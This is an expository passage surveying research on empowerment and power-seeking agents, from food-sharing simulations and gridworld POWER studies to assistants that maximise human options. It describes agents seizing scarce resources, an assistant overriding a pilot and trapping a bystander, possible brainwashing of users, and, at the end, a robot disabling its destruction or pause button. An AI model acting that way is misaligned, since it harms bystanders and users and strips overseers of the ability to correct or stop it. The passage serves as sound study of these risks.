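In *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, Guckelsberger and Polani (2014) gave three empowerment-driven agents a shared supply that could run out. On its turn, an agent can consume two units or do nothing. An agent that skips a turn becomes needy, and it dies if it also skips the next one. The supply holds at most 12 units and grows by zero, one or two units after each agent's turn. Each agent observes only its own condition and the size of the supply.

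To calculate its empowerment, an agent has to predict what the others will take. Guckelsberger and Polani had the agents start by assuming either that the others were greedy and consumed on every turn, or that they were parsimonious and consumed about half the time. The agents slowly corrected this assumption when it was wrong.

With the fastest growth, six units of food arrive per round and two greedy rivals take four. The supply stays level if the agent consumes and rises by two if it doesn't. Because the supply can never fall, an agent that starts with a full supply can't reach any lower level. Empowerment was therefore lower when there was more food. Agents that looked more than one turn ahead consumed whenever they could, to stop the supply from rising.

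With slower growth, only three units arrive per round, so the supply falls by one if the agent abstains and by three if it consumes. The agent can no longer return to higher levels, and empowerment rises with the size of the supply. Under the same measure, an agent maximizing empowerment would run down the food supply when food is plentiful but preserve it when food is slightly scarce.

Under slight scarcity, agents that expected restraint from the others consumed when the supply was large and abstained when it was small. Those with longer horizons began saving at higher supply levels. When the supply didn't grow, agents that expected restraint and looked more than three turns ahead saved from the start. Agents that expected greed in that case could become indifferent between eating and dying if they had a short horizon and the supply was below seven units, because they foresaw the same outcome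 either way.

Guckelsberger and Polani also counted survivors in 21,600 simulations. After four rounds, agents that had expected restraint survived at much higher rates, at least at some levels of scarcity. After eight rounds, the agents' starting assumption made little difference.

The experiment shows that an agent's beliefs about its rivals can change how much it takes, even when its reward and the amount of food stay the same. It doesn't show that scarcity makes option-keeping agents share, because these agents had no private store and could save food only by leaving it in the common supply, where the others could take it. An agent with a private store would have the same reason to take food early as A had to pick up the coin.

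### Turner's conjecture about other agents

These agents had an option-keeping reward. For agents with ordinary goals, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources to the detriment of others when γ is close to 1. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner explains this detriment with an example from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine turns the whole planet into computing hardware to prove a mathematical conjecture. The machine has no hostility toward people, but leaving them any matter would lower its chance of success because it couldn't use that matter for the proof.

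Harris and Suo (2022) looked for this kind of competition in a series of gridworld experiments that includes *Instrumental convergence*. They began with one agent in a maze. To estimate POWER, the average over goals defined earlier, they drew reward functions at random and worked out the best policy for each. With γ = 0.01, all the junctions had about the same POWER, because the agent cared only about where it could go next. With γ = 0.99, a few cells near the middle of the maze had the highest POWER. Far-sighted agents with different goals are more likely to get in each other's way if they all do best from the same few cells.

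On a three-by-three grid, an agent that looks only one step ahead, with rewards random between 0 and 1, has a POWER of 0.75 in a corner, 0.80 on an edge and 0.83 in the centre. If a second agent then occupies the centre and the two can't share a cell, an agent on an edge loses one of its four possible next cells, and its POWER drops to 0.75. The second agent can take away a position that would have been useful for most goals, even if its own goal is quite different.

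Harris and Suo then added a second agent, so that one stood for a human and the other for an AI with the upper hand. Even when the two had unrelated goals, they tended to compete over which states were useful to be in. Avoiding this took a deliberate effort to align their goals. The result supports half of Turner's conjecture, that agents without conflicting goals may still harm each other's prospects. The experiment doesn't test whether agents accumulate anything, because an agent in a maze can occupy only one cell at a time.

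The conjecture also requires that taking resources is better than the alternatives. In the energy example, the agent could gain 1.48 bits by taking its rival's 15 units. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, the agent would need at least a 40 per cent chance of success to prefer attacking to doing nothing, and at least 57 per cent to prefer attacking to collecting 15 unclaimed units. So how much the agent harms others depends heavily on how strong they are and whether unclaimed resources remain.

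### Assistants that give people options

An assistant can be rewarded for keeping a person's options open instead of its own, so it doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested this in a gridworld where an assistant moves blocks out of the way of a simulated person walking towards a goal. An assistant that tries to infer the goal can get it wrong and leave a block on top of it. Increasing the person's empowerment would solve this, because when the person is next to the block, moving it away gives them another place to go. However, inaccurate estimates of empowerment occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

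A proposal from 2022 would go much further and make humanity's long-term empowerment almost the entire objective of an advanced AI. The argument is that having more options will help people get whatever they turn out to value, so over a long enough period, an AI that maximised their options would do much the same as one that maximised what they value. A learned model of human values would guide the AI in the short term. This argument goes beyond what the power-seeking theorems prove. In the earlier example of the three gardens, leaving the coin was better for two of the three goals, even though taking it increased POWER.

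One objection is that the AI could leave a person with more resources and options later in either of two ways. It could gather resources and give them to the person to use for the rest of their life, or it could brainwash the person into wanting power more, so that they gather more resources themselves. Most people would welcome the gift but be horrified by the brainwashing.

The proposal's defence is that an AI more capable than people could make someone rich much more effectively by producing the wealth itself than by brainwashing them. That may be true, but it makes brainwashing inefficient rather than wrong. The AI could do both, and if it had already given the person everything it could produce, changing their character might be the only way left to make them richer.

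How serious this is depends on exactly what the AI maximises. The person's empowerment at a single moment doesn't depend on their wishes, but an AI that maximises their total empowerment over many future moments has a reason to change those wishes, because someone who loves power will spend more of those moments in powerful positions.

### Would the assistant let the person spend?

Critics of the proposal also worry that the assistant would favor people saving resources and never using them. In the apple shop, suppose the person has four coins and can take any number of steps, and the assistant counts how many apples the person could end up with. There are five possibilities before the first purchase and four after it, because the person can no longer end up with none. Buying an apple therefore reduces the person's empowerment by 0.32 bits, and an assistant that valued only the person's options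 would try to prevent it. It would accept the person paying a coin at a gate to a large hall if the hall added more options within the horizon than the coin did. By the same reasoning, it would object to spending on dinner but approve of spending on tools, tickets and training, because these open up later options.

With a horizon of four steps and one coin per step, a person with 100 coins can buy an apple without losing any empowerment, since they still have more coins than they can spend in time. But with no step limit, buying the first apple reduces their empowerment by 0.014 bits. An assistant that gave even a little weight to the person's wishes would accept that small loss. The same weight might not outweigh the loss of 0.32 bits for someone with four coins, or of one bit for someone spending their last coin, so the assistant would interfere most with the people who have the fewest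 coins.

Defenders of the proposal accept that concern for the long term favours saving and investing over spending. They suggest giving later options less weight, to match how people discount the future, and relying more on learned human values for everyday choices. Both would help, but they bring back the need to find out what people want, which the proposal was meant to reduce.

The problem extends beyond money to cases where people want to commit themselves to one thing, like the protester who asks to be tied to a tree. Du and colleagues saw a version of this in a second task, where an assistant helped a pilot land a spacecraft in a simple video game. When the reward put too much weight on the pilot's empowerment, the assistant overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, because a craft can still go anywhere until it lands.

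### Helping one person at another's expense

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment*, when one pendulum maximised another's empowerment, the second could get upright with a motor that would otherwise have been too weak. In a flock of 100 agents, one leader pursued its own empowerment and all the others pursued the leader's. The leader's empowerment increased, but the others lined up and gave up their own freedom to turn.

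The agents in that flock were all helpers. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies how a bystander is affected when an assistant helps someone else, the user, in a gridworld. The user and the bystander aren't competing, since each gets a reward for reaching a goal and both can stand on the goal square at once. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal. It is trained with one of four rewards based on the user's options, such as an estimate of the user's empowerment or the number of places the user could reach.

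In one layout, the user starts in a corner behind a box, and the bystander has to leave through a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to push the box into the hallway, which freed the user and trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but never did, because its reward didn't depend on the bystander.

Limiting what the assistant could do didn't protect the bystander. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. A bodiless assistant that could move any box also reduced the bystander's empowerment. When Yang and colleagues gave a bodiless assistant the power to freeze the bystander for four steps, it used that power more and more as training went on. The reason may be that people can't walk through each other in these worlds, so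 a frozen bystander is less likely to get in the user's way and make the results of the user's actions less predictable.

Yang and colleagues then moved the keys and goals to make 110 versions of the hallway layout, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Every version had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so this result doesn't estimate how often it would happen elsewhere. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect needs a bottleneck, in this case a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time. The hallway is scarce, like the coin between A and B, but the assistant blocks it and doesn't keep it.

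The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 52 per cent of the 106 layouts, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it had no significant effect on it. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only them. Yang and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, because the assistant is meant to work for the user. Someone designing a hospital robot might disagree, and prefer a robot that helps a nurse a little more slowly to one that shuts patients in their rooms.

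### A measure based on goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace channel capacity with a measure of how reliably a person can achieve many possible goals. Each goal is an event that the person might want to bring about. For a person in a given state, the measure is:

W = log₂(sum over goals g of V(g)^ζ)

V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they tried, given what they know, the mistakes they make and what others are likely to do. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which reduces the weight of unreliable goals. Heitzig and Potham use ζ = 2.

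If a person can achieve any of k goals with certainty, W is log₂ k, the same as empowerment in a deterministic world. The two measures can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, one that leads to A or B and another that leads to C or D. The outcome always shows which toss they chose, so their empowerment is 1 bit. But they can achieve each outcome at most half the time. The squared probabilities sum to 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so W is 0 bits.

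Human error also gives W a saturation point that channel capacity doesn't have, because a person with more options is more likely to pick the wrong one. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With ζ = 2 and β = 2, this is about six. An assistant that maximised W would therefore stop at six options and have no reason to collect resources just to offer a seventh, whereas one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

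V(g) depends on the assistant's own behaviour, which helps with the problem of spending. If the assistant always stopped the person from buying apples, their probability of getting one would be zero however many coins they had. An order that the assistant never carries out gives the person no power, so the assistant has a reason to obey. It may ask for confirmation first, since this reduces mistakes and keeps the choice open a little longer. In one simple version of the model, where the person makes an error one time in ten, the assistant asks twice and then obeys.

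To combine people, Heitzig and Potham don't add up their bits. The assistant's reward in each state is:

U = −(sum over people of 2^(−ξW))^η

With ξ = 1, as they recommend, each person contributes one divided by their effective number of options. If two people have 2 bits each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. An action that leaves one of them with 1 bit and gives the other 10 would raise the total number of bits from 4 to 11, but it would also raise the sum to slightly more than 0.5, so the reward would fall. Similarly, no gain for one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for taking someone's last bit. But gains for several people can. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking one person's bit while giving the other two a very large number of bits lowers the sum to just over 1, so the reward rises. Yang and colleagues' assistant added up empowerment directly,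 so it lacked even this limited protection.

The exponent η, which is slightly above 1, discourages inequality in power across time. This makes it less attractive to keep people poor now so that they can be rich later, but a gain that lasts long enough can still outweigh a temporary loss.

Heitzig and Potham don't want the assistant to maximise even this measure fully, because if the measure leaves out something important, full maximisation may push whatever is missing to an extreme. Their assistant chooses actions at random, with probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β_r), where Q is the action's long-term value (always negative here) and β_r was 5 in their experiment. If two plans have values of −1 and −1.1, the assistant picks the better one 62 per cent of the time. If the values are −1 and −2, it does so 97 per cent of the time. So it has little incentive to seize a further resource for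 a tiny improvement in the score, but it will also sometimes do something clearly worse, as in the 3 per cent of cases where it picks the plan with a value of −2.

Their only learning experiment was a small gridworld with one robot, one person and a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because there was only one person, the experiment couldn't test the rule for combining people or show what happens when someone else needs the key.

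The robot's own power is also a concern. Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot doing research for people might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than it gives them. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because it couldn't help anyone once destroyed. It might also disable its pause button if it believed it was very helpful. These are instrumental goals of the kind Omohundro described, and a robot that could help people more with extra energy or computing power would have a similar reason to acquire them.
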